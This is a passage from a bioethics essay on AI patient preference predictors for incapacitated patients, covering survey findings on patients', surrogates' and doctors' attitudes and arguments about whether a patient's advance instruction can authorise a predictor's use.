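Families also might not predict better after reading old messages, since previous conversations between patients and surrogates don't seem to have made surrogates more accurate. Researchers could test this with healthy people, who can say which guesses about their choices were right. They could compare relatives who get no help, relatives who read a selection of the person's messages, and relatives who see a model's prediction.

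### What patients, relatives and doctors want

Most patients say they would want a predictor if it made decisions more accurate. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey by Wendler and colleagues that asked 1,169 patients about incapacity after a car accident. Of these, 78.9 percent supported using a predictor and 15.2 percent opposed it. In other research, most patients preferred the method that best predicts their wishes to one that spares their family stress. Only about 22 percent put their family's involvement first even if the family didn't know what they wanted.

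But only 7 percent of the patients surveyed wanted doctors to follow the prediction over their family's objection. About 54 percent wanted their family to receive the prediction, and another 18 percent wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected. The survey therefore supports using the prediction as evidence, but gives much less support to using it to overrule relatives. The respondents were also judging a hypothetical tool that they were told to assume would improve accuracy.

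Of 26 experienced surrogates in an interview study that Refolo and colleagues cite, 21 favoured predictors and 5 opposed them. However, they overwhelmingly thought that the decision to use one should be theirs. Some would ignore an accurate prediction because they had chosen what they thought was best for the patient, not what the patient would have chosen. A patient who wants the most accurate method may therefore not get it unless they say so in advance.

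Doctors are more hesitant. For *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024), Benzinger, Epping and colleagues surveyed 400 German anaesthesiologists and internists. Asked about risks, 146 mentioned the dehumanisation of decisions, while 46 mentioned wrong predictions. One wrote, "A decision based on demographic data is precisely not an individual one". The most common hope was that predictions would speed up decisions.

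No hospital is known to use a patient preference predictor for treatment decisions. Refolo and colleagues found no working prototype for clinical practice in early 2025. Starke and colleagues have since shown that a model can predict survey answers, but Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype of the personalised version. *Patient preference predictors revisited* attributes the lack of use to the design of existing models, which don't account for the setting, the timing or the people involved. For example, a family in a neurological intensive care unit may have to decide soon after a brain injury.

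### Choosing the method in advance

A patient's own instruction could change how much authority a prediction has. Suppose Ruth, who is 60 and healthy, writes that doctors should follow a particular predictor if she loses capacity and her other instructions don't cover the situation.

Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that an advance directive is an act by which a person decides, and not only evidence of what they would choose. Ruth's instruction is also such an act, although it decides the method of choosing her treatment rather than the treatment itself. Because she gave that instruction, doctors who follow the prediction are carrying out her decision even if the prediction is wrong about the treatment, just as a vote cast by an authorised agent still counts as the voter's own. Without her instruction, the prediction would only be evidence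 about her. Her instruction therefore gives the prediction a procedural standing that accuracy alone could not, though she may have chosen the prediction for its accuracy.

This standing has limits. Marchegiani reports the bioethicist Marco Annoni's argument that respecting a patient's autonomy requires following preferences the patient expressed through an act of self-determination. Ruth has performed such an act, but she has not decided anything about ventilators or feeding tubes. If she had written down a view about ventilators, that view should take priority over the prediction.

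She also can't withdraw her instruction once she is unconscious, whereas people with an AI representative can overrule it while they are awake and paying attention. She therefore has to settle more when she consents. She should know how often the predictor is wrong for people like her, and in which direction. The developer may replace the model before she needs it, so her instruction should say whether it covers later versions. She might also set limits, for instance that nobody may withhold resuscitation because of a prediction alone. If several models are equally reasonable and accuracy can't decide between them, her choice of one is a good reason to use it.

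Most patients will have left no instruction about how others should predict their wishes, and other patients' support for a method doesn't replace that instruction. Mainz (2022) argues in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* that people's preferences about how others predict their wishes may matter as much as their preferences about treatment. In his example, Adam does not want his estranged mother to have any say, even though she is the only relative who knows that he would refuse life support. Excluding her, as he wishes, would lead to treatment he doesn't want.

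Mainz applies the point to the roughly 15 percent of patients who reject the predictor. If 15 percent of patients wanted to refuse life support, nobody would think this alone justified withholding it from everyone, so he asks why a minority's preference about the method should count for less than its preference about treatment. A hospital could predict which patients would object to the predictor, but the best tool for that might be the predictor itself, and some patients might object to that use too.

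Based on the survey's figures, using a predictor for 1,000 patients who had left no instructions would go against the wishes of about 152 of them, while never using one would go against the wishes of about 789. A hospital could reasonably give the prediction to the family by default, because most patients supported that use. But it should not claim that these patients had authorised it, and it should let people opt out in advance.

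One objection is that anyone willing to fill in a form about predictors could write an advance directive about treatment instead. Funer and Hempeler would like developers to put at least as much effort into helping people write directives. But directives are often vague or don't fit the situation that arises, while an instruction about the method can cover situations that nobody foresaw.

Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a personalised predictor could draft an advance directive, which the person would correct and approve while still competent. If a patient crosses out a line refusing a feeding tube, her doctors have her decision and the developers can record the prediction as an error. Doctors would then use the predictor only for situations that the directive doesn't cover, and only if the patient had agreed to that.
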